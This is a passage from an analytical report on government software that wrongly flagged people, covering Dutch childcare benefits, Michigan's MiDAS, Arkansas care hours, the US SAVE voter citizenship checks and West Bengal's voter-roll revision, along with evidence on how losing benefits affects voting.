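The model only selected people for examination, while the ruinous debts came from a rule that humans had chosen. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a parent with a bill of €13,000, an allowance of €12,000 and receipts for €12,900 had to repay the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €100 at most. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could ask for less.

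Some of the best-known cases began with investigators rather than the model. The investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped the allowances of all its clients, many of whom had a migration background. The authority refused ordinary payment plans to parents it considered culpable, and some parents lost their homes. By 2023 the government had recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

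A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government of Mark Rutte resigned in January 2021. In the scheduled election two months later, Rutte's party rose from 33 seats to 34. The four coalition parties together rose from 76 to 78 and formed the next government. The Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to 9, although one of its members of parliament had done much to expose the affair.

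The pandemic dominated that campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about the affair. The affair may also have hurt the governing parties later. Pieter Omtzigt, who had helped expose the scandal from inside one of them, founded his own party and won 20 seats in November 2023, while the party Rutte had led fell to 24. By then, voters had other reasons to be dissatisfied, including housing and migration.

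### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraud in benefit claims by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings over weeks the person had not worked, making an honest claim look false. The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped using once they found a job. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case.

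The consequences were harsher than in Australia. Fraud requires intent, but the software inferred intent from a discrepancy or a failure to respond. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93 percent were wrong (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The reviewed cases may not have been representative, but a larger state review in 2017 also found high error rates. About 40,000 findings had been made by the software alone, and 85 percent of them were wrong, as were 44 percent of the roughly 22,600 in which an official had taken some part. The officials may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped, but a 44 percent error rate suggests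 that some human involvement was a poor safeguard.

The two groups total about 44,000 false findings. In 2015, the agency stopped making findings by software alone. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much help severely disabled people received at home under Medicaid. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours. The state then kept the nurse's questionnaire but had software sort the answers into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

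The state reasonably argued that two nurses might give different hours to people with the same needs, whereas a formula would treat them alike. Some people received more hours under the formula. But neither the nurse nor the patient could explain a cut, and a small change in one answer could move someone into a category with far fewer hours. The litigation also revealed that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, mistakes that patients could hardly have found from the letters they received.

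Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several patients. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017, and in May 2018 a county judge struck down the rule that had introduced the formula because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The judge did not have to decide whether the formula was fair. A state that loses for this reason can adopt a similar rule after giving proper notice. Arkansas moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

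| System | What the software did | Which human choice did most of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compared averaged with reported income | Treating a missing explanation as a debt |
| Dutch risk model | Selected applications for examination | Reclaiming the whole allowance |
| MiDAS | Found fraud from discrepancies or silence | Letting findings stand without review |
| Arkansas formula | Assigned hours of care | Removing the nurse's discretion |

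### Carelessness, party and exposure

A government that wanted to harm its opponents could learn from these four cases. An easily checked calculation affected 433,000 Australians. Failing to reply to a letter counted against people who might never have read it, few of those affected could see how the software reached its result, and officials who doubted the scheme's legality did not stop it. None of this depended on motive, so a system designed to hurt one party's supporters could have used the same letters and deadlines.

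The documented motives, however, were to save money and catch fraud. Robodebt's designers promised the cabinet A$1.7 billion in savings. In the Netherlands, parties on both sides of parliament pressed for strict enforcement, and the Labour leader Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership over the affair. The Dutch model's use of nationality is strong evidence of discrimination but almost no evidence of a plan to win elections, because people without Dutch nationality cannot vote in national elections.

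A welfare system with no partisan purpose can still treat the two parties' voters differently. *Making the Cut* (Broberg, Tähtinen and Walsh, 2025) studied benefit sanctions in the United Kingdom, where job centres can cut the payments of people who miss appointments or fail to look for work. It compared parliamentary seats that the governing side had narrowly won with seats it had narrowly lost, which should otherwise be similar. Although the rules were national, sanction rates were 0.8 percentage points, or 18 percent, lower in the seats the governing side had won.

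This is the best evidence against the claim that national welfare rules operate without regard to party. It does not show that ministers ordered the difference, which could have arisen if government MPs were better at getting local offices to be lenient. Sanctions also leave more to local staff than Robodebt did, because Robodebt's averaging formula worked the same way in every district and gave local officials little opportunity for favoritism. A test for Robodebt would compare debts per benefit recipient in seats the government had narrowly won with those in seats it had narrowly lost.

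All four systems were exposed, but similar failures that nobody exposed would not be known. A system that wrongly refuses benefits to a small number of people, or to people who cannot find a lawyer, may run for years undetected. Exposure also depended on courts, journalists and members of parliament whom the government did not control. Where the governing party controls them, the same errors could last much longer.

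It is unclear whether exposure of these failures lost the responsible governments many votes. Australia's governing coalition won the 2019 election while Robodebt was still running. It lost in 2022 to the Labor Party, which had promised a Royal Commission that the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes as a "key election commitment". Labor evidently thought the issue would help it, but many other events in those three years could also have affected the result.

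### What welfare clients learn about government

The political scientist Joe Soss gave an early account of how welfare offices might affect their clients' politics. In *Lessons of welfare* (1999), he argued that people take their treatment by the agency as evidence of how government works in general. He compared clients of two American programmes. In the first, which gave cash to poor families, caseworkers could summon clients and ask about their private lives, and clients tended to conclude that speaking up was useless or risky. Clients of the second, which provided disability insurance, had more control over their dealings with the agency and were more confident that officials would listen. They were also more likely to vote.

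The two groups differed in many ways besides their experience of the agency, so the comparison alone cannot establish the cause. Later work reviewed in *Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* nonetheless fits Soss's account. Programmes that impose work requirements and close supervision seem to discourage political participation, whereas those that clients consider fair, and that give them some say, can encourage it. If Soss is right, Robodebt's letters could have had political effects even if nobody intended them, and even on people who later got their money back.

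A Finnish experiment provides much better evidence of cause and effect. In 2017, the government randomly selected a group of unemployed people and gave them an unconditional basic income for two years. Schafer and co-authors combined official records with surveys and found that the basic income raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points. Among marginal voters, who vote in some elections and skip others, the increase was 6 to 8 points. Because selection was random, differences in background between the two groups cannot easily explain the result. But the experiment made life easier for people, and taking a benefit away need not have an equal and opposite effect. The experiment also provided income and removed conditions at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two raised turnout.

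### Losing benefits and voting less

The closest evidence on how losing benefits affects turnout comes from Tennessee's Medicaid cuts of 2005. Haselswerdt and Michener compared turnout in the elections for governor before and after the cuts, in 2002 and 2006, and found that it did worse in counties that lost more coverage. *Could Medicaid Coverage Losses Dampen Voter Turnout?* (Aboulafia, 2023) reports that turnout was 0.24 to 0.36 points lower for each percentage point of enrolment lost. The cuts removed about 3 percent of the state's population from the programme, so the same relationship would imply a statewide fall in turnout of 0.7 to 1.1 points.

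That drop is surprisingly large. If it came only from people who lost coverage, it would mean roughly one lost vote for every three to five of them, in a kind of election that many poor people skip anyway. Some of the drop may have come from their relatives and neighbours, as Soss's theory would allow, or poorer counties may have been losing voters for other reasons.

Evidence on coverage gains points in the same direction but is less consistent. *Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* describes research that found that when some states extended Medicaid to more people in 2014, voter registration rose in counties with many newly eligible residents, relative to similar counties across the state border. The rise in registration was still visible in 2016, but turnout rose only in 2014. *Gains in health insurance coverage explain variation in Democratic vote share*, which covers presidential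 elections from 2008 to 2016, found that each additional percentage point of insurance coverage was associated with turnout 0.21 points higher in states that had not extended Medicaid and 0.10 points lower in states that had.

There is an important exception to the general pattern. In the 1990s, American states cut cash welfare and required recipients to work. Dave, Corman and Reichman, in *Effects of Welfare Reform on Women's Voting Participation*, found that the reform made low-income women about 4 percentage points more likely to vote, an increase of about a tenth. The effect appeared mostly in presidential elections and was larger in states with stronger work incentives. It seemed to come from higher employment, education and income.

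This conflicts with the Tennessee study less than it may seem to, because many women who left welfare in the 1990s got a job, whereas a person who loses health insurance or receives a false debt notice gets nothing in exchange. But it does show that cutting a benefit does not always lower turnout. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that receiving benefits raises turnout across Europe, Latin America and the United States and that cuts reduce participation. This describes most of the evidence fairly but oversimplifies the effects of the 1990s reform.

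### Which party gains

The studies do not consistently show that cutting poor people's benefits hurts the party they favour by lowering their turnout. Tennessee's Democratic governor seems to have lost votes because of the cuts there, but Kogan thinks people more likely switched their votes than stayed at home, since lower turnout should also have hurt Democrats in other races. The governor still won by the largest margin in nearly 25 years, and the effect was gone by the next elections for governor.

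In Missouri, a Republican governor made similar cuts in the same year. Democratic candidates for the state legislature gained in 2006 in the counties that lost the most coverage. Kogan attributes this largely to politicians' decisions, because Republican incumbents in those areas were more likely to retire and their party left more seats uncontested. In both states, then, the party that made the cuts did worse in the short term. In the 2008–2016 study, each one-point gain in insurance coverage was associated with a 0.36-point gain in Democratic vote share, which also fits the idea that voters reward or punish whoever they hold responsible.

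A government that cut off its opponents' benefits to lower their turnout would need far more victims than most of these systems had. Suppose Michigan's 44,000 false fraud findings each concerned a different person, one in four of those people stopped voting as a result, and 60 percent of those who stopped would have voted for the same party. That party would have lost a net 2,200 votes. Donald Trump won the state by just under 11,000 votes in 2016, in the closest presidential contest in its history.

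The voting system can weaken the effect further. A seat in the Dutch parliament took about 70,000 votes in 2021, so even if the affair had stopped every recognised victim from voting, the lost votes would have amounted to less than one seat. Robodebt reached many more people, but Australia fines citizens who do not vote, and about nine in ten of them turn out. Most people who lost faith in the government after receiving a false debt notice still voted, and could vote against it.

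## The federal citizenship check of American voters, 2025–2026

The benefit systems Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS counted an unanswered letter against the person who should have received it. In 2025 some American election offices began counting unanswered letters against voters, using a federal database designed for benefit offices, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE). SAVE dates from 1987. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it so that other agencies can check whether an immigrant qualifies for unemployment insurance, health care and similar programmes.

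### From benefit checks to voter rolls

Election officials could use SAVE before 2025 but rarely did. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that an office had to pay for each search, could look up only one person at a time, and needed the person's DHS immigration number, which election offices rarely have. SAVE also returned nothing about citizens born in the United States.

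On 25 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told DHS to give state and local officials free access to federal citizenship data, as Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* describes. USCIS had 30 days to comply. It dropped the fees, let states upload thousands of names at once, and connected SAVE to Social Security records and later to passport records. Officials could then search by Social Security number, and later by just the last four digits.

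David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, told activists on a video call in June 2025, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks." ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, which obtained a recording of the call, found that DHS was still adding data when states began to use the tool. Jennings's superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the work was reckless or untested, but in November the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, called the system "nascent and untested".

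SAVE combines the four digits with a name and a date of birth, so searching on only four digits is less of a weakness than it sounds. In the earlier example of two states with 500 Maria Garcias each, also requiring the last four digits to match would cut the expected chance matches from about 14 to about 0.0014. Florida's felon list often confused one person with another, but most of the errors officials have traced in SAVE come from outdated federal records for the right person.

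### One voter in Denton County

Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became an American citizen more than a decade ago. He votes in Denton County, north of Dallas. PBS News' *Critics fear a midterm purge* reports that he temporarily lost his voter registration in the autumn of 2025.

By that September, Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters. SAVE first looks up each person's citizenship in the Social Security records. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they naturalise, and the records may still list them as non-citizens afterwards. When that happens, SAVE searches other federal databases. The most accurate records are DHS's own, but searching them requires an immigration number, which the state does not have.

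Nel's passport would also have proved that he was a citizen. "You should know that I'm a citizen, that the passport exists," he said. The Texas search may have missed the passport because USCIS did not yet have access to passport data. The agency later told Missouri that it had gained that access only after running the state's first search in October.

In October the state sent the flagged names to the counties, and Denton County received 84. Counties mailed notices asking for documentary proof of citizenship, and voters who did not respond within 30 days could lose their registration. Nel's passport had expired, and he was waiting for a new one when the county cancelled his registration.

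The Texas Tribune explains that a voter in this position can return to the roll immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an election office or a polling place. This is a better safeguard than Georgia's applicants or Florida's supposed felons had, but it helps less if the voter never saw the letter and arrives at the polls without proof.

Some citizens who never went through naturalisation are also at risk. USCIS told Congress that common errors involve people who were born abroad to American parents and never obtained an official record of citizenship, and people who became citizens automatically as children when a parent did. Government databases may still list the second group as permanent residents. Citizens born in the United States seldom face these problems, so SAVE's errors have a clear disparate impact on citizens born abroad.

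### Errors in Texas and Missouri

Texas announced in late October 2025 that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential non-citizens. The state sent the names to the counties without checking them against its own driver's licence records, although the licensing agency requires proof of citizenship or lawful presence and keeps copies. Some counties asked the agency themselves, and Potter County quickly confirmed that three of its nine flagged voters had proof of citizenship on file.

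ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 Texas counties with flagged voters and got usable data from 97. They found that at least 87 flagged voters in 29 counties were citizens, more than 5 percent of those flagged in the counties that had checked. All three flagged voters in Duval County were citizens, as were six of the eleven in Moore County.

The tool also found people who should not have been registered. In Denton County, 14 of the 84 flagged voters had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that none of the 14 had voted.

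In May 2026 Texas asked the licensing agency to check all 2,724 names, and the check took about six weeks. At the end of July the state told counties to reinstate the citizens it had identified, nine months after sending the list and two months after the spring primaries. By mid-September it had confirmed that at least 578 of the people flagged were citizens, according to Hutzler (2026), in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*. If the state had checked with the agency before sending the list, most of those citizens would probably never have received a letter.

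Missouri began more cautiously, uploading the records of only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect. But it then told county officials to block the flagged voters from voting while the state investigated. Clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. In Boone County, the second person listed had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, and his form bore the initials of the election worker who had helped him. On its lawyer's advice, the St. Louis election board did not change its voters' status. Some 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House to object.

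When a reporter asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the flags, he said that was a "good point". In January 2026 the state sent counties shorter lists and told them to restore the voters it had dropped from the lists.

| Place | Voters flagged | Later found or treated as citizens | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, September 2026 | 2,724 | At least 578 | 21% |
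| Denton County, Texas | 84 | At least 12 | 14% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | About 10 to 20 | 10–21% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

The Missouri figures count the people the state removed from its lists after the federal data improved. Travis County's figure comes from PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). In an earlier filing, the county said the licensing agency had already verified 65 of the 97, but the later, lower estimate followed the county's own investigation.

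The known error rate in Texas rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent as officials checked more records. It could rise further, because a citizen who ignores the letter and has no proof on file looks the same in these counts as a non-citizen who ignores it. Nobody has published how many of the 578 citizens lost their registrations, so the number of wrongful exclusions is unknown.

### How accurate is SAVE?

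USCIS told Congress in spring 2026 that it had lowered SAVE's target accuracy rate from 99 to 97 percent, and that the actual rate had fallen from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported the change and noted that both rates apply to manual checks, which USCIS staff make when records contradict someone's claim to be a citizen. The agency said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees.

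These percentages are of little use for judging voter rolls. States had by then run some 60 million voter searches. If 2 percent of those had produced a false flag, SAVE would have wrongly flagged 1.2 million people, but by March it had flagged only about 25,000 in total. For the same reason, the 98 percent figure measures the performance of USCIS staff more than the risk to a flagged voter, though a supporter of the programme called it "pretty happy" news for a government system.

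The first systematic study of how SAVE performs on voter rolls appeared on 7 December 2026. Friedman and Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center collected results from election offices, with detailed data from four jurisdictions, and compared SAVE's flags with what officials later learned about each person. SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked as possible non-citizens, and 22 percent of those flagged turned out to be citizens. Stella reports in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* that the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

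Some coverage turned this into a claim about all voters. Nissenbaum (2026) writes in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters, but the two percentages together give about one in 25,000 of the voters checked. Four jurisdictions that kept good records are also not a random sample of the country, and the Missouri lists suggest that the error rate depends heavily on which federal data SAVE could search at the time.

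The study concludes that SAVE works poorly as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. SAVE confirms almost everyone's citizenship, which leaves officials with a few thousand names to investigate out of many millions. For example, Utah's April 2026 audit of more than 2 million voter records identified 27 non-citizens and 25 likely non-citizens.

The centre also proposed an alternative using HAVV, a Social Security system that election offices have used since 2004 to verify people who register with a Social Security number. Congress could authorise HAVV to report citizenship too, which would give the check a firmer legal basis than an executive order. But HAVV would rely on the same agency's records, so somebody would still have to update the citizenship entries.

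### When a flag becomes a decision

Broderick defends SAVE by saying that it only supplies information. He told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that a voter is fine if SAVE can confirm citizenship, and that otherwise the state has to decide whether the person belongs on the roll. But a spokeswoman for the Texas secretary of state said that her office had not reviewed the flags before sending them to the counties because it was not an investigative agency.

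Each office could therefore say that the next one was responsible for the decision. Frank Phillips, the elections administrator in Denton County, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who had not supplied proof of citizenship by the deadline, despite his "gut feeling" that "more of these are citizens than not." His only alternative was to disobey the state. Nikhel Sus, a lawyer for the groups challenging SAVE, objects that this arrangement places the burden of proof on voters, who can lose their registration by missing a letter.

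Defenders are right that the software did not remove anyone. Offices responded differently to the same kind of flag. Dee Wilcher, the clerk in Anderson County, Texas, gave flagged voters "many chances", and Missouri planned to allow 90 days for a reply. The critics' argument is stronger where the rule gave a clerk nothing to decide, as when Texas combined a 30-day limit with instructions to cancel. It is strongest in Missouri, which told officials to suspend voters before anyone had investigated.

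A flag can also have consequences that a county cannot prevent. Broderick told a conference that when SAVE flags voters as non-citizens, their names go to DHS for possible criminal investigation. By March 2026, more than 20,000 names had gone to the department's investigative branch. A wrongly flagged citizen has little reason to fear conviction, but some naturalised citizens may decide that registering to vote is not worth the risk of an inquiry by immigration authorities. No study has measured whether this happens.

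### The litigation

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued DHS over the expanded system. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington blocked it, ruling that the database had "trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens" and put their right to vote at risk. DHS paused some of the new features, but another federal judge soon ordered it to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had an earlier settlement with the department. Neither ruling stopped Texas from pursuing the people SAVE had already flagged.

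A federal appeals court refused to pause Sooknanan's order, so the administration went to the Supreme Court. On 25 September the justices granted a stay, which suspends the order until the appeal is over (docket, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). In an unsigned opinion, the Court reasoned that blocking SAVE would impede federal efforts to help states run the midterm elections. The stay does not settle whether the system is lawful.

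Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. According to Knutson (2026), in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*, she argued that the use of Social Security data breached the confidentiality rules in the Social Security Act and that no other law authorised it. She also thought that the majority had weighed the harms wrongly, and that the burden on "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government from being barred from doing something it probably had no authority to do. Stella, in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*, quotes her comparing the majority's reasoning to a seesaw with weight on only one side.

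The stay came 39 days before the midterm elections, within the 90-day period when federal law forbids systematic removals from the voter rolls. Stephen Richer, a former Republican election official in Arizona, therefore expected little to change. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal* (2026), he wrote that the decision might even be a small win for the accuracy of the rolls.

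The Justice Department argues that the 90-day limit does not stop a state from removing individual voters whom the federal government has flagged. If courts agree, a state could run its whole voter roll through SAVE and treat each removal as an individual one. The law professor Rick Hasen warned after the stay that a few states might try mass removals. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a separate case about the 90-day rule, so the protection that limited SAVE's effect in 2026 may not exist in 2028.

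In another pending lawsuit, voting-rights groups and voters claim that Texas discriminated against naturalised citizens by using outdated data when better records were available. Unlike the case against DHS, this one concerns what an election office must do before it acts on a flag.

### Flags, margins and party

The number of flags is tiny compared with the margins in large elections. Trump carried Texas in 2024 by more than 1.5 million votes. If Texas had removed all 578 flagged voters known to be citizens, and all of them would otherwise have voted, 80 percent for the same party, that party would have lost a net 347 votes.

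The estimated national effect is also small. If every state had run its registered voters through SAVE, roughly 174 million people in all, and the rates in the December study held everywhere, SAVE would have flagged about 31,000 people, about 6,900 of them citizens. If those citizens split a more realistic 60–40 between the parties, removing all of them would reduce one party's margin by fewer than 1,400 votes nationwide. Numbers that small could decide only a very close local race. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) likewise found, five weeks before the election, no removals large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms.

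Illegal voting by non-citizens is even further from deciding elections. Contreras (2026), in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*, reports that Texas referred 117 people for investigation in September 2026 and that the state and federal governments announced charges against seven. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) counts 125 confirmed or suspected cases in Texas and Maricopa County, Arizona, among more than 20 million registered voters. Texas found 578 wrongly flagged citizens, almost five for each person it referred. But the harms are not directly comparable, since many of the 578 may have kept or quickly regained their registrations.

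There is no published evidence that SAVE's errors favour either party, and no study has compared the politics of wrongly flagged citizens with those of other voters. Texans do not register by party, but official records show which party's primary they have voted in, so a researcher with the names of the wrongly flagged citizens could make a rough comparison. Naturalised citizens would be a poor proxy for Democrats, because surveys suggest that they split fairly evenly in the 2024 presidential election, after favouring the Democrats much more heavily in 2020.

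The evidence of partisan intent is suggestive at most. Republican secretaries of state have been the most enthusiastic users of SAVE, and Jennings promoted it to a network led by one of Trump's former lawyers. Chris McGinn, who heads an association of Texas county election officials, called the state's use of SAVE "more political and appearance-based" than practical. Wanting to look tough on illegal voting is a political motive, but it differs from planning to remove the other side's voters. Texas's Republican secretary of state, Jane Nelson, questioned SAVE's accuracy in a letter to USCIS in April 2026.

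Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained* argues that the flags could matter more as propaganda. An administration could announce that thousands of non-citizens are on the rolls, omit how many of the people flagged are citizens, and use the number to dispute a result it dislikes. In December 2025 Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights division, said that checks had found "several thousand noncitizens" on the rolls. When NPR asked whether these were confirmed cases, the department declined to comment (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

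This route to electoral influence doesn't require the check to be accurate or to remove many voters, so the arithmetic above does not rule it out. But it does require courts or election officials to act on the claim. Before the 2026 midterms, the administration tried to get states to throw out thousands of ballots and largely failed.

### The merged records and their other uses

SAVE's expansion joined records that federal agencies had collected for separate purposes. DHS published the legally required notice of the change on 31 October 2025, according to *Unprecedented Expansion of SAVE* (2025) by NILC, an immigrants' rights group. By then Texas had run its whole voter roll through SAVE. The Justice Department also asked every state for its voter list and sued 30 that refused. By the end of July 2026 it had lost 18 of those cases.

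Another executive order, issued in March 2026, directed DHS to compile "State Citizenship Lists" of the adult citizens living in each state. The Supreme Court noted in a case about the order that states do not have to use the lists. SAVE produces a short list of people under suspicion, but a state that relied on a citizenship list could question anyone missing from it. Every gap in the federal records could then wrongly exclude a citizen, much as every typing error could under Georgia's exact-match rule.

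The government has already deliberately entered false information in one of these databases. In April 2025 the Social Security Administration, at the request of DHS, added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its records of the dead. Banks, employers and benefit agencies rely on these records, so a person listed as dead can lose a job, a benefit or access to a bank account. Many of those listed had entered the country lawfully under programmes that the Trump administration had since ended, and they held valid Social Security numbers. The White House said it wanted to encourage them to leave. It also said they had criminal records or were on a terrorist watch list, but it published no evidence for this.

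The people listed as dead were not citizens, so the episode did not affect any voter roll. But it is the clearest American example in this period of officials using a record to exclude people, rather than tolerating its errors. It resembles Turkey's cancelled passports more than Texas's outdated citizenship entries, because a single false entry cut a person off from many institutions at once, and each institution had to be persuaded separately that the person was alive.

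The same records reach election offices through SAVE, which had flagged more than 330,000 voters as dead by March 2026, about thirteen times as many as it had flagged over citizenship. The 90-day limit does not cover removals for death, so an official could get a voter removed shortly before an election by falsely recording them as dead. The voter could easily fix this by appearing in person if the polling place could restore the registration that day. No evidence has emerged that anyone has used a false death record this way.

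## India's voter-roll software and the West Bengal election, 2025–2026

By March 2026, the American SAVE system had flagged about 25,000 voters as possible non-citizens. In the Indian state of West Bengal alone, election software flagged 13.1 million voters in December 2025, about 17 percent of the roll. Officials then deleted 9.08 million names, most for reasons unrelated to these flags, before the state election in April 2026. The Trinamool Congress (TMC), which had governed West Bengal since 2011, lost that election to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India.

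### The Special Intensive Revision

The Election Commission of India runs national and state elections and supervises the voter rolls. The constitution makes it independent. But under a 2023 law, a panel of the prime minister, another minister and the leader of the opposition recommends its three members, so the governing party has a majority on the panel.

A Special Intensive Revision rebuilds the voter roll by visiting every household, whereas in most years officials amend the existing roll. The Election Commission ordered the first of a planned national series in the state of Bihar on 24 June 2025. Chief Justice Kant (2026) writes in *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* that the Commission gave two reasons: nobody had revised Bihar's roll intensively since 2003, and migration and the growth of cities had changed the population a great deal since. By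 the Commission's count, about 2.2 million people on a roll of 78.9 million had died, 3.6 million had moved away or were missing, and 0.7 million had registered more than once. If those figures are roughly right, the case for a thorough revision was strong.

The method put the burden of proof on voters. A booth-level officer, responsible for the voters of one polling station, brought each household a partly completed form. The draft roll left out anyone who did not return it by the deadline. In most American states, a voter who is suspected of having moved and ignores a letter about it stays on the roll for two more federal elections. The Commission accepted a place on Bihar's 2003 roll as evidence of eligibility, but anyone not on that roll had to produce documents from an official list.

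In October 2025 the Commission extended the revision to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal. It also dropped the document requirement for voters who could trace themselves or a relative to a roll from 2002–2004, a step officials called mapping. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, claimed that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database".

### How the software flagged voters

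The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, used internal records, training sessions and interviews with officials to piece together how the software worked. It found no written manual, and the Commission did not answer the group's questions.

The process in West Bengal started with the paper rolls of 2002. The Commission digitised them, and a program converted the names, mostly in Bengali script, into English letters. Booth-level officers then helped voters find their own name, or a parent's or grandparent's, on the old roll and typed the details into an app. The software compared these details with the digitised roll and flagged a voter for a "logical discrepancy" if the entry broke any of several rules, which the Reporters' Collective lists. The last column gives possible innocent explanations.

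| Check | What triggered a flag | How an eligible voter could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The relative's name differed from the old roll | A misreading, an abbreviation or another spelling |
| Descendants | More than six voters named the same ancestor | A large family over two generations |
| Parent's age | A gap of less than 15 or more than 45 years | An older father, or a wrong age on the old roll |
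| Grandparent's age | A gap of less than 40 years | Two generations of early marriage |
| Gender | The recorded gender did not fit the name | A typing error, or a name that men and women share |

Officials in the state of Uttar Pradesh described different limits, with a minimum age gap of 18 years between parent and child and 50 years between grandparent and grandchild. Without a manual, outsiders cannot tell which limits applied where, or when they changed.

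The software used rule-based record matching, like Florida's felon list and Georgia's exact-match rule, rather than a modern AI model. People chose the conditions in advance, and the program applied them to every entry.

The software mishandled the surname Xalxo, which is common among the Oraon, an indigenous community. Most of them spell it with an X in English, but the old roll gave it in Bengali letters, which the software converted by sound into "Khalkho". The Reporters' Collective explains that if a woman correctly named her father as Xalxo, the software would flag her because the two spellings did not match. The same thing happened to families who had shortened Mohammed to Md or Sheikh to Sk, or changed Chattopadhyay to Chatterjee.

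Some of the rules could have worked as proxies for religion, though none mentioned it. Md and Sk are common abbreviations in Muslim names. Muslim families in India were also larger on average when many of these voters were born, so more of them would exceed the limit of six descendants. Without a breakdown of the flags by rule and religion, this is only a plausible guess.

Poor digitisation could have produced a large share of the flags. A senior state official told the Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitised rolls were 95 percent or 60 percent accurate. About 68 million voters in West Bengal had linked themselves to the old roll. If the software had read 95 percent of the names correctly, it would have flagged about 3.4 million people because of misread names alone.

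On 24 November 2025 the Election Commission told the Supreme Court that its program for finding duplicate registrations gave variable results, and that many suspected duplicates turned out to be different people. Eight days later the Commission switched the program back on without the field checks that its manual required.

### From flags to hearings

At first, only "unmapped" voters had to attend a hearing. These were about 3.2 million people in West Bengal who had not linked themselves to anyone on the old roll. The first notices went out on 27 December 2025. Two days later, the state's election office acknowledged errors in the digitised rolls and let officers excuse people whose names they could find on the paper copy.

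The Commission then extended the hearings to voters with logical discrepancies. Their number had reportedly fallen from 13.1 million to 9.5 million by 2 January, without any public explanation. Unnamed officials told the press that only 2.4 million would receive notices, but the Commission kept changing its filters. By 24 January officials had prepared more than 15 million notices for both groups and delivered about 9.5 million, but only about 3 million people had attended a hearing.

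By law, a registration officer in each constituency decides who belongs on the roll. The Commission assured the Supreme Court that these officers signed each notice after "application of mind" and that there was "no automated generation of notices". But two officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, told the Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, each would have less than half a minute per notice. A senior official said that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree".

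These officials spoke anonymously, but their accounts agree with one another and with the number of notices. Booth-level officers could have resolved many of the flags because they knew the families. One said that half the people summoned in his booth could have stayed at home if he had been allowed to choose. Another sent a notice even if the names differed by a single syllable, because "I will not risk it". Officers could get into trouble for excusing an ineligible voter, but not for sending an unnecessary notice.

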